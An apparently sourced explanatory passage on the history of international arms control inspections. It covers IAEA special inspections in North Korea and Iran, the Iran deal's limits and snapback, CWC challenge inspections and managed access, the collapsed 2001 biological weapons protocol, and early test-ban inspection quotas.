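The agency's strongest tool under INFCIRC/153 is the special inspection, which can take inspectors outside the agreed points if their information is inadequate. The agency and the state must consult first, and any extra access needs the state's agreement. If they disagree, the board can declare the matter essential and urgent and call on the state to comply.

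Until 1991 the agency had little occasion to use it. After the Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found that Iraq had run a large secret bomb program, partly at a site that ordinary inspectors had visited regularly but where they had seen only the buildings Iraq declared. In 1992 the board confirmed that special inspections could extend to undeclared places.

The first test came in North Korea, which joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion, from damaged fuel at its Yongbyon complex. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the proportion of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. Samples the agency took at Yongbyon indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite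 photographs also showed what looked like two hidden stores of nuclear waste, whose contents might have shown how much plutonium it had made.

In February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of the two sites. Romania had invited one the year before, but this was the first time the agency had demanded one from an unwilling state. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear material. The board backed Blix and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT, blaming American military exercises with South Korea and the agency's use of American intelligence.

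The board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider withdrawing, but imposed no sanctions. China, which could have vetoed sanctions, abstained even on this mild resolution. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended.

The inspection never took place. In 1994 North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that made it impossible for the agency to reconstruct how much plutonium the reactor had produced. That October it signed the Agreed Framework with Washington, freezing its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and the promise of two modern reactors. The deal put off the inspection until those reactors were well under way, but it collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT again in January 2003, claiming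 it had only one day of notice left to serve, and tested a bomb in 2006.

The inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months, using a few samples, and alerted other governments many years before the country's first nuclear test. But they could not enter the two sites without its consent, and the Council's members did not agree on how to force the country to let them in. The agency has not formally demanded a special inspection of an unwilling state since, even in Syria, which refused it further access after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007.

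### The Additional Protocol of 1997

After Iraq and North Korea, many governments wanted the agency to look for undeclared activity as well as checking declared material. In May 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state signs on top of its safeguards agreement.

A state with a protocol has to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, research that involves no nuclear material, and its general plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. Inspectors can go to other buildings on a nuclear site, and to places the state hasn't declared if they need to clear up a question. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, which reveal past work long after the equipment has gone. The state may still shield commercial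 or military secrets, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer the agency's question another way.

The protocol lets outsiders see more of a state's program but gives them no more power to block it. A state that declares a ten-year enrichment plan is informing the agency and doesn't have to wait for a reply before going ahead.

About 140 states have brought a protocol into force. One incentive is that the agency can reduce routine inspections once it concludes that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities. Hiroshima for Peace counts 69 non-nuclear-weapon states under reduced inspections at the end of 2021. But the protocol is voluntary, and some of the countries that matter most have not joined. Brazil, which has its own enrichment technology and is developing a nuclear submarine, argues that the nuclear powers should disarm before others accept further inspections.

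### What pushed Iran towards a deal

Iran's safeguards agreement, which the IAEA (1974) published in the standard form, has been in force since 15 May 1974. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that the country was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replied that it had not yet been obliged to report the plant. It had a case, because the old timetable it still followed required the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A state could therefore build much of a program in private. But inspectors soon found that Iran had also imported and processed uranium without declaring it, which clearly breached the agreement.

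Iran voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol from late 2003 until February 2006, when the board reported it to the Security Council. The Council ordered it to stop enriching uranium and passed four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010. Iran refused to stop, arguing that the NPT gives every member the right to peaceful nuclear technology. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium, and American officials estimated that it could produce enough material for one bomb within two or three months.

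The sanctions that hurt most came from the United States and the European Union. In 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil, and Washington threatened to shut foreign banks out of the American financial system if they dealt with Iran's central bank. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half between 2011 and 2013. Israel was openly considering an attack, and the United States said it would use force if necessary to prevent an Iranian bomb.

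Iran kept adding centrifuges throughout the worst years of the sanctions, so pressure alone does not explain the deal. Two political changes helped. In 2013 Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the country's isolation. The American government also stopped insisting that Iran give up enrichment altogether. After an interim agreement in November 2013, Iran reached a final one in July 2015 with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the EU.

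### Caps, approvals and expiry dates

The Iran deal went beyond inspection by limiting declared, safeguarded activities that would have been lawful in any other NPT member. Its main restrictions were set to expire after fixed periods.

| Restriction | Duration |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Outside approval of purchases of listed nuclear-related goods | 10 years |
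| Enrichment to 3.67% at most | 15 years |
| A stock of no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium | 15 years |
| No reprocessing of used fuel | 15 years |
| Monitoring of the production of key centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete. American officials estimated that it would then need about a year to make enough material for a bomb. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again.

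The purchasing channel gave each country in the deal a veto over certain sales to Iran. A government whose companies wanted to sell Iran any of a long list of goods, such as special valves and high-strength metals, had to submit the sale to the Security Council. A working group of the countries in the deal, including Iran, then had 20 working days to review it, with a possible extension. If nobody objected, the group recommended approval and the sale normally went ahead. If one member objected, the others could take the sale to a higher body, the Joint Commission, which could approve it only by consensus.

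A proposal was approved unless a member of the group objected, which protected Iran against delay. Governments submitted a few dozen proposals in the first years, and the group approved most of them and rejected a handful. Iran also needed the Joint Commission's approval to build large hot cells, the shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium by remote control. This gave the commission a small veto over construction on Iranian soil.

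Iran gave up less than it might seem by accepting the channel, because the earlier sanctions had banned such sales outright and the veto replaced that ban. A state can accept an outsider's veto much more easily when the alternative is a total ban.

The deal also set a deadline for access, which had been missing in North Korea. If the agency wanted to visit an undeclared place and couldn't agree with Iran within 14 days, the Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to comply. Five of the commission's eight votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could together outvote Iran, Russia and China. Critics objected that 24 days would give Iran time to clean up a site. Supporters answered, correctly, that traces of uranium are very hard to remove. However, work that uses no nuclear material, such as testing explosives,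 leaves much less behind.

If Iran broke its promises, UN sanctions could return through a "snapback" mechanism. Any participant in the deal could complain to the Security Council of serious non-performance, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Baruch had tried in 1946 to abolish the veto on punishment. The 2015 negotiators kept the veto but made the return of sanctions the default, so a veto would restore sanctions instead of blocking them.

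Opponents of the deal, above all the Israeli government and most Republicans in the US Congress, attacked the expiry dates. They argued that Iran had only to wait before it could build an enrichment industry of any size with international approval. Defenders pointed out that Iran would still be bound by the NPT and the Additional Protocol, and that it would never have accepted permanent limits that applied to no other country. Both sides were probably right. Because the limits were temporary, Iran could present them as a way back to equal treatment, but the deal looked worthless to people who expected Iran to seek a bomb eventually.

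### The American exit and its consequences

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, complaining that its limits would expire and that it did not restrict Iran's missiles. The agency's inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, apart from two slight overruns in its stock of heavy water in 2016. The United States reimposed its own sanctions, including penalties for foreign companies that traded with Iran, and European governments failed to find a way round them.

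Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then exceeded them step by step from July 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. In April it began enriching uranium to 60%, far above the 3 to 5% most power reactors use and not far below the 90% suited to weapons. Its original safeguards agreement remained in force, so inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants and measured the growing stock of enriched uranium.

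The first attempt to use snapback failed. In August 2020 the United States claimed that it still counted as a participant for this purpose, but nearly all the other members of the Security Council replied that a country couldn't leave the deal and keep its rights under it.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly because Iran had never explained traces of uranium found at undeclared sites. That day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran declared a further enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors were to visit the next day. Israel attacked on 13 June and the visit never happened. The United States bombed Natanz, Isfahan and the underground plant at Fordow on 22 June. In response, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

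Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. The vote to keep the sanctions lifted failed, and they returned at the end of September, three weeks before the option would have expired. Russia and China opposed the move but could not stop it, as the designers of the reversed default had intended. Both have since refused to recognise the sanctions as valid. After the sanctions returned, Iran abandoned the procedure for resuming inspections that it had agreed with the agency earlier in September.

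### Where inspection stands in late 2026

Another war began on 28 February 2026, with new strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities. In a report of 13 November, the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back in, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. At the agency's board six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that inspectors have not entered any of the plants bombed in June 2025 since those strikes. Their only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

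The agency does not know where Iran's enriched uranium is. Its last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, the stock would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency also does not know the exact location of the new plant at Isfahan or whether the plant contains nuclear material. Libnanews points out that the agency's inability to rule out diversion is not evidence that Iran has diverted any material.

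Iran blames the break in monitoring on the countries that bombed it. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, quotes the country's ambassador, Reza Najafi, as saying that to hold Iran responsible is to blame the victim. This argument has some force, because governments accept inspectors partly because openness is supposed to make them safer, and the IAEA had been inspecting some of the plants that Israel and the United States attacked for years.

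But it does not release Iran from its obligations. INFCIRC/153 lets a state restrict access for longer if unusual circumstances require it, but the state and the agency must then promptly arrange another way for the agency to do its work. The four Western governments say that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has found no technical reason why inspectors could not return now. Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only as long as Iran stays in the NPT.

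## Chemical weapons inspections accepted, biological weapons inspections refused

Governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in January 1993, a month before the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection. The CWC's negotiators had tried to take away a suspected state's right to refuse inspections. The treaty bans chemical weapons for every member, so it avoids the complaint of unequal treatment made against the NPT. It entered into force on 29 April 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries it out.

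OPCW inspectors routinely visit weapons stores, destruction plants and chemical factories that members have declared. By June 1999 Britain had received 28 such visits, 19 of them at present or former defence sites, according to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament. Because a government that makes nerve gas in secret won't declare the factory, the CWC also lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state, which is called a challenge inspection.

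### The procedure, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections are in Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and in an annex called *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

A government that suspects another of a breach sends a request simultaneously to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. The request names the country, the airport or other point of entry, the type and size of the site, and the suspected breach, along with the information behind the suspicion. The requesting government can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel, because the other state is entitled to only 12 hours' notice before they land.

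The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting for the inspection.

Western states hold ten of the Council's 41 seats, and blocking an inspection takes 31 votes. If the United States demanded an inspection of a non-Western member, neither country could vote, and the other 30 non-Western members together would fall one vote short of blocking it. If the rule had instead required 31 votes in favour, any 11 members could have blocked an inspection by not voting. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty does require a vote in favour of an inspection.

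Once the 12 hours have passed, the accused state has no right to refuse the inspection, though it can slow it down.

| Hours after the team lands | Latest point at which the step must happen |
|---|---|
| −12 | The state learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The state accepts the boundary the accuser has drawn, or proposes another |
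| 36 | The state has taken the team to the edge of the site |
| 108 | The team gets access inside the boundary the accuser drew |
| 192 | The inspection ends, after at most 84 hours |

The perimeter determines where the inspectors wait. The state can propose a different perimeter, but it must enclose the whole of the original. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the state's perimeter stands. A wider perimeter keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings and gives the state more room to hide things. While they wait, inspectors watch the exits, check lorries, and sample air, soil and waste water in a strip 50 metres wide around the outside. They may not search people or private cars on their way out.

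According to the timetable in the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), inspectors start work 27 hours after landing in the quickest case and 108 hours after landing in the slowest. The slowest case gives the state five days from the first warning. Masahiko Asada's chapter in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) cites arms control specialists who thought five days too short to remove every trace of a chemical agent from the vessels used to make it. If they are right, the delay matters less than whether the inspectors reach those vessels.

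The team sends the director-general a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base and a final one within 30 days of the inspection. The final report goes to every member and also describes how much access the state gave. The Council then considers whether anyone has broken the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, the Council can make it pay some of the costs. If the Council finds a breach, it can recommend measures to the conference of all members. The conference can suspend a state's rights in the organisation or take the matter to the United Nations, but neither it nor the Council can order a factory to close.

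### How a state can show a site without showing its secrets

Inside the perimeter, the state and the inspectors negotiate over what the team may see, which the CWC calls "managed access". The state may lock away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. An AI laboratory would want to protect its code in similar ways. The state may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular banned substances are present. It may have inspectors pick a sample of rooms at random instead of seeing them all, or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a sensitive area.

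In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. It might lift part of a cover or let them look into a room from the doorway. The OPCW has also fitted its instruments with software that shows only whether a sample contains a listed chemical.

Much of the evidence that a state can prove compliance while protecting its secrets comes from British rehearsals. From 1988 Britain held six practice inspections at government sites to test this, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). John Walker of the British Foreign Office later described the lessons to a workshop in Washington, which Tucker (2002) reported in detail in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The British concluded that inspectors could have some access to even the most secret building if the staff prepared it carefully. They also learned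 not to be too helpful, because inspectors became suspicious when their hosts steered them around a site.

Other rehearsals went less smoothly. At one chemical plant, dozens of cars drove out during a shift change, and the inspectors could monitor only the large trucks. In Brazil, inspectors who spoke Spanish but not Portuguese understood about three quarters of what their hosts told them. The accusing state may send an observer if the accused state agrees. In one British exercise, the observer had a secret list of things to find out, so the hosts confined him to a small room. He then called a press conference and accused them of hiding information.

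Participants in the 2002 workshop thought that American military sites gave some of the worst briefings, because staff tried to reveal as little as possible. So the British experience may be a better guide to how managed access works with well-prepared hosts than to how it works in general. The rehearsals also took place among friendly parties, and none involved a state that was really hiding weapons.

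### Washington demands open inspection, then retreats

The United States was the first to demand inspections that nobody could refuse. In April 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating forum in Geneva. People summed up its inspection clause as "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal". The U.S. Army's *Chem Inspection* points out that the clause applied only to places under government control. This was a large qualification, since the Soviet state owned its country's industry and the American government did not.

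Many observers suspected Washington of offering terms it expected Moscow to reject, and Moscow did reject them at first. In 1986, American officials called the Soviet refusal of short-notice inspections a key obstacle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stall on Chemical Arms, U.S. Aides Say*. But in August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory challenge inspections. By December the Soviets had agreed to all the main provisions of the American verification plan, which the Federation of American Scientists described as "contrary to expectations". The Americans then had to seriously consider allowing foreign inspectors into their own secret bases.

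Britain had proposed a compromise in 1986, under which a state that needed to keep inspectors out of a place could offer other proof that it was complying. Hansard's *Disarmament policy* records a minister's claim that the version then under negotiation came largely from this proposal. Canada and the Netherlands reported a joint trial inspection to the Conference on Disarmament in January 1991, and Britain and Germany reported two the following month. Poland told the Conference that summer about one at Soviet military sites on its territory.

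In May 1991 Bush, by then president, stopped insisting on the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and on keeping a small stock until every country able to make them had joined the treaty. Other governments had disliked both positions. The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* reported that this left challenge inspection as the main open question, and that other countries had never been as keen as the United States on the "anywhere, anytime" approach.

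On 15 July 1991 the United States itself abandoned it. In a joint paper with Britain, Japan and Australia, it proposed that the state under suspicion should have the final say on the perimeter and much more time before inspectors arrived. CBW Events' *July 2021 selections* (2021), part of a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, collects the reactions. Pentagon sources told reporters they feared that inspectors' vapour samples might reveal the special chemicals in the Stealth aircraft's radar-evading skin. Martin Lancaster, a congressman who followed the talks, estimated that the change would make the treaty no more than 10 or 15 percent verifiable. Two other critics, including former CIA director William Colby, pointed out that the United States had never rehearsed managed access at any of its secret sites.

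The British government had wanted inspectors to have more freedom than the paper allowed, but sponsored it anyway. Ten days later an opposition member asked whether the government still supported inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". The minister replied only that intrusive inspections remained essential (Hansard 1991).

France then proposed amendments to strengthen inspection, with support from most Western governments and the Soviet Union. Negotiators agreed on the final text in August 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Decades, Accord Reached on Chemical Arms Draft Treaty* (1992). The text is a compromise between the two American positions. The accused state can ultimately impose its own perimeter, but it must still let inspectors inside the perimeter its accuser drew.

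Chemical companies also shaped the treaty. They had more to fear from routine inspections than from challenge inspections, since most challenges would presumably concern military sites. American, European and Japanese manufacturers advised negotiators on what inspectors could usefully check and how to protect trade secrets, and several opened plants for trial inspections. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists a June 1991 British report on practice challenge inspections at civilian plants. Cooperation suited the industry, which wanted to distance itself from poison gas and preferred one set of rules to a growing number of national export restrictions.

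### The Senate's consent and the president's right to refuse

The United States signed the CWC in January 1993, but the Senate took more than four years to approve it. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of its Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition. He argued that the treaty could not be verified, that the most dangerous countries would stay out or cheat, and that foreign inspectors would learn American companies' secrets.

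The start date put pressure on the senators, because enough other countries had ratified the CWC for it to enter into force on 29 April 1997 whatever the Senate did. If the United States stayed out, it would have no seat on the Council and no Americans among the inspectors. Members would also have to stop trading certain chemicals with non-members from April 2000, a rule that *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* later wrote into American trade law. The industry's main trade association, which supported the treaty, warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales.

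The Senate consented on 24 April, five days before the deadline, by 74 votes to 26, with 67 needed. It attached 28 conditions, one of which forbids sending samples from American sites to foreign laboratories. It struck out several others that would have blocked ratification. According to Asada's chapter in Thakur and Haru, one of these "killer conditions" was a test that defined a militarily significant violation as one ton of chemicals.

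The United States enacted its law implementing the treaty in October 1998. The law lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". Nothing in Article IX allows this. Managed access lets a state protect secrets during an inspection, but the state must still admit the inspectors. Asada concludes that a president who used this power would put the United States in breach of the treaty.

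In the United States, Bureau of Industry and Security rules also require a warrant if the owner of a site does not consent to an inspection. The government may need several warrants for a large site with several owners. The treaty requires a state to give as much access as its constitution allows, so a judge's refusal to issue a warrant need not be a breach. A president's refusal to allow an inspection would be much harder to defend.

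The Senate probably wouldn't have approved the treaty without assurances that the government could protect its secrets, and no president has yet had to decide whether to use this power. Even so, other governments can cite the law against the United States. When American officials accused Iran of cheating in 2003, the Iranian delegation replied that the United States was violating the treaty, partly through its implementing law.

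### Why nobody has demanded an inspection

No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2006 (Thakur and Haru 2006), or by the CWC's 25th anniversary in April 2022, although members have often suspected violations. In a March 2026 statement to the Council, the UK government (2026) accused Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals" and expressed concern about reports of chemical weapons in Sudan.

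In the clearest early case, the United States had by 2003 accused Iran for years without asking for an inspection. That year it told the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention that Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents and had probably made nerve agents. The best explanation is that it feared finding nothing. The accuser has to name a site, and finding that site empty would reveal little about what is happening elsewhere. But many people would take a clean report as proof of innocence, which would make sanctions or an attack harder to justify.

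The United States had already had such an experience in the summer of 1993, when it publicly accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched the cargo in a Saudi port, with American experts present, and found none. China demanded an apology. This was not an inspection under the CWC, but it showed officials how a failed search could hurt the accuser.

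During the treaty negotiations, the United States also resisted giving the Council a clear power to rule on whether a state had broken the treaty. The Council may only "address any concerns" about compliance. This protects an accuser from an official finding that it was wrong, but it also makes a clear verdict less likely, even after a successful inspection.

Governments may also fear retaliation. Any country that the United States challenged could demand to inspect an American military site in return, and the president would then have to admit inspectors or break the treaty. Cuba had already accused the United States of violations at its base at Guantánamo Bay. But fear of retaliation does not explain why Britain never requested a challenge inspection. The British had practised receiving inspectors for years, rehearsed again in June 1999, and argued at the OPCW that frequent challenges would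 make the threat more credible.

A request could also expose the accuser's intelligence, because it goes to all 41 Council members, who pass what they learn to their governments. In 2002 Iran itself was a member. But the CWC requires only a concern, not a particular standard of proof. Experts at the workshop that Tucker reported thought an accuser could rely largely on press reports and need not reveal its sources. The inspectors would still need precise information to know where to look, which the accuser could pass to them through its observer. This reduces the risk of a leak but does not remove it.

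None of these explanations works well for Syria. It joined the CWC in October 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb it, but its forces kept using chemical weapons. Quinn told the Security Council that an OPCW investigation team had found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force carried out a chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, which injured at least 35 people (*The United Kingdom remains committed to eradicating the threat posed by chemical*). The victims' injuries were public, so accusers had little intelligence to protect. The prospect of a challenge inspection did not deter the Syrian government.

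Members had easier ways than a formal challenge to send inspectors to Syria. A Council decision of September 2013 let them name further sites there for inspection. The OPCW can also investigate an alleged attack at the request of a member or on its director-general's initiative, and can send a team within 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017).

After a suspected chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites. The law journal article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, a research centre at Barzah near Damascus, twice in 2017 and found no treaty violations. Those visits may mean that the three countries bombed the wrong building, or that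 another inspection would have given Syria another clean report. Chlorine makes inspections even less conclusive because it has many ordinary uses, so a cylinder of it proves little without evidence of an attack.

Other governments' attitudes also make it politically harder to request a challenge inspection. India compared such an inspection to entering somebody else's house and argued that it should never become routine. Many developing countries want members to exhaust private consultations first, although Article IX does not require this. A government that made the first request would therefore draw attention to itself as well as to the country it accused.

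Asada suggests that two friendly states could set a precedent by arranging an inspection over a technical question. They would have little to lose, and the OPCW would get practice. This might make the next inspection easier, but it would provide little evidence about whether a hostile state would admit inspectors.

### Two cases where the CWC requires permission

Two other provisions of the CWC come closer to a veto than challenge inspection does. They apply to states that have declared chemical weapons or the plants that made them.

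Members must destroy their former chemical weapons plants unless the conference of all members lets them convert a plant to civilian use. The state must apply for permission and show a compelling need. After the Council makes a recommendation, the conference decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. A state that gets permission must remove the specialised equipment, may not make the most dangerous listed chemicals at the plant, and must admit inspectors for ten years.

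Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have allowed states to convert about a quarter of the nearly one hundred plants they declared to peaceful use, and most of the converted plants are in Russia. When Libya joined in 2004, it wanted to make medicines at Rabta, its former mustard gas factory, but the deadline for conversions had passed the year before. The other members changed the rules to allow it.

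A state also needed permission to miss the deadline for destroying its weapons. The deadline was April 2007, and the conference could extend it by five years at most. In December 2006 it gave the full five years to Russia and the United States, which had by far the largest stocks, on conditions that included visits by Council delegations to the destruction plants.

Russia and the United States missed the second deadline too, and the treaty allowed no further extension. In December 2011 members voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let them finish destroying their chemical weapons under closer reporting. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. A refusal would have put both countries in breach without speeding up the destruction.

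Governments could accept these vetoes fairly easily because they had already agreed to give up the weapons and the plants. As with Iran's purchasing channel, outsiders could only grant exceptions to a ban. The votes also concerned old programs that most owners wanted to get rid of.

### The refusal of July 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is older than the ban on chemical weapons. It forbids members to develop, make or keep biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. After the Soviet Union and Iraq turned out to have run large secret programs, members set up a group in 1994 to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations and inspections. By the spring of 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise text.

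On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. His speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), explains why the chemical model did not persuade Washington. The group worked by consensus, and its talks soon collapsed.

Mahley mainly argued that inspectors can recognise a chemical weapons plant but not a biological one. The ingredients of nerve gas are toxic and corrosive, so factories need special equipment to make them, and it is economical to make them in only a few places. Finding an undeclared plant of this kind is enough to raise questions. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could work on weapons. Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States in the thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, and it changed constantly.

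So governments would declare an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. Most visits would be to the countries with the most biological sites, which Mahley considered the least likely to cheat. American officials had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not yield reliable information.

This overstated the case somewhat. Between 1991 and 1995 UN inspectors in Iraq uncovered much of a hidden biological program, partly by tracing imports of growth medium, the food on which laboratories raise bacteria. Iraq had bought many tonnes more than its hospitals could use. But the Security Council had given the inspectors powers that no treaty would, and they still needed four years. Iraq could also obstruct them. In July 1996 a biological team planned to visit for eight days but left after two because Iraq insisted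 on choosing whom the team could interview, according to CBW Events. Washington was right that a few announced visits a year would catch little, but more thorough inspection wasn't useless.

Trade secrets were also harder to protect in biology. A chemical inspector can usually check whether a few listed substances are present without seeing the recipe. According to Mahley, a biological plant's layout or total capacity might reveal its methods or market to a competitor. He added that a company that used its right to hide things from inspectors might look guilty. American drug makers opposed routine visits, and some had bad memories of the early 1990s, when Russian experts toured Pfizer plants under an agreement with the United States and Britain.

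The objection is weaker than it looks, because chemical companies had feared similar losses and managed access had largely reassured them. By 2001 OPCW inspectors had been inspecting factories for several years. But the chemical industry had helped write its inspection rules, while the drug companies mostly tried to keep inspectors out.

The two cases differed most in defence research. In 1997 the United States had secrets to protect, including its Stealth aircraft, but it did not want to keep its chemical weapons. Congress had ordered most of the stockpile destroyed in 1985. In 2001 the country had what Mahley called the most extensive biodefence program of any at the talks, and work on defences can look much like work on weapons. Declaration rules broad enough to stop a cheat from hiding its program among the exemptions would therefore expose American research.

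Six weeks later, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a small germ factory in Nevada to see whether terrorists could do the same, tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, and planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax to test a vaccine. Officials described the work as defensive, but several specialists thought that parts of it came close to breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. The protocol could have required the United States to explain the work to foreigners. It's hard to tell how much this influenced the decision, since officials would probably not have mentioned it in Geneva.

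The expected benefits also differed, which may have mattered as much as the technical arguments. By ratifying the CWC, the United States gained a promise from other countries to destroy their chemical weapons, as it was already doing with its own. The protocol's prospective members had given up biological weapons decades before, so it offered only inspections, which Washington thought wouldn't work. The United States would also have lost trade and a seat on the Council by staying out of the CWC, which would have entered into force without it. Refusing the protocol carried no such penalty. The other governments could in principle have gone ahead without the United States, but they didn't.

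Some of them blamed the draft less than the new George W. Bush administration, which was also turning against other treaties. Mahley replied that American objections went back to 1995 and that the Senate would not have approved the text. He also complained that some delegations wanted to remove protection for business secrets and abolish the export controls that Western countries ran among themselves. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, which shows that it was not just seeking a better draft.

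The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Its members set up a working group in December 2022 to consider verification again. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how the system would distinguish a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory.

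## The nuclear test ban: inspection that needs a vote

A nuclear test shakes the ground and may release radioactive gas, which outsiders can detect. This makes a test ban easier to check than a ban on biological weapons. But a small underground test looks much like an earthquake, and governments have argued since 1958 about who may visit the site of a suspicious tremor and who decides whether to send inspectors.

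### Twenty inspections, then seven, against three

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were testing bombs in the atmosphere, and people around the world were increasingly afraid of the radioactive fallout. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They proposed 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, write that the scientists expected this network to detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. (A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

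The scientists did not settle how the body running the network would decide on an inspection. The three governments began negotiating that October and soon stopped testing while they talked. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over all the system's important operations, while the United States wanted the data to trigger inspections as automatically as possible. In May 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested that the two sides agree on a fixed number of inspections a year, so that nobody would need to vote on each one. After that they argued mostly about the number.

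Verifying a test ban required on-site inspections. Kennedy (1962), in *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, explained that seismometers could locate a significant underground event but usually could not show whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. To find out, a team had to visit the site, study the rocks and radioactivity, and drill.

A chronology in TIME, Burr and Montford's documents and Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) show how the two positions changed.

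| Date | American figure (inspections a year) | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 1959 | About 100, in internal discussions | A fixed but small number |
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

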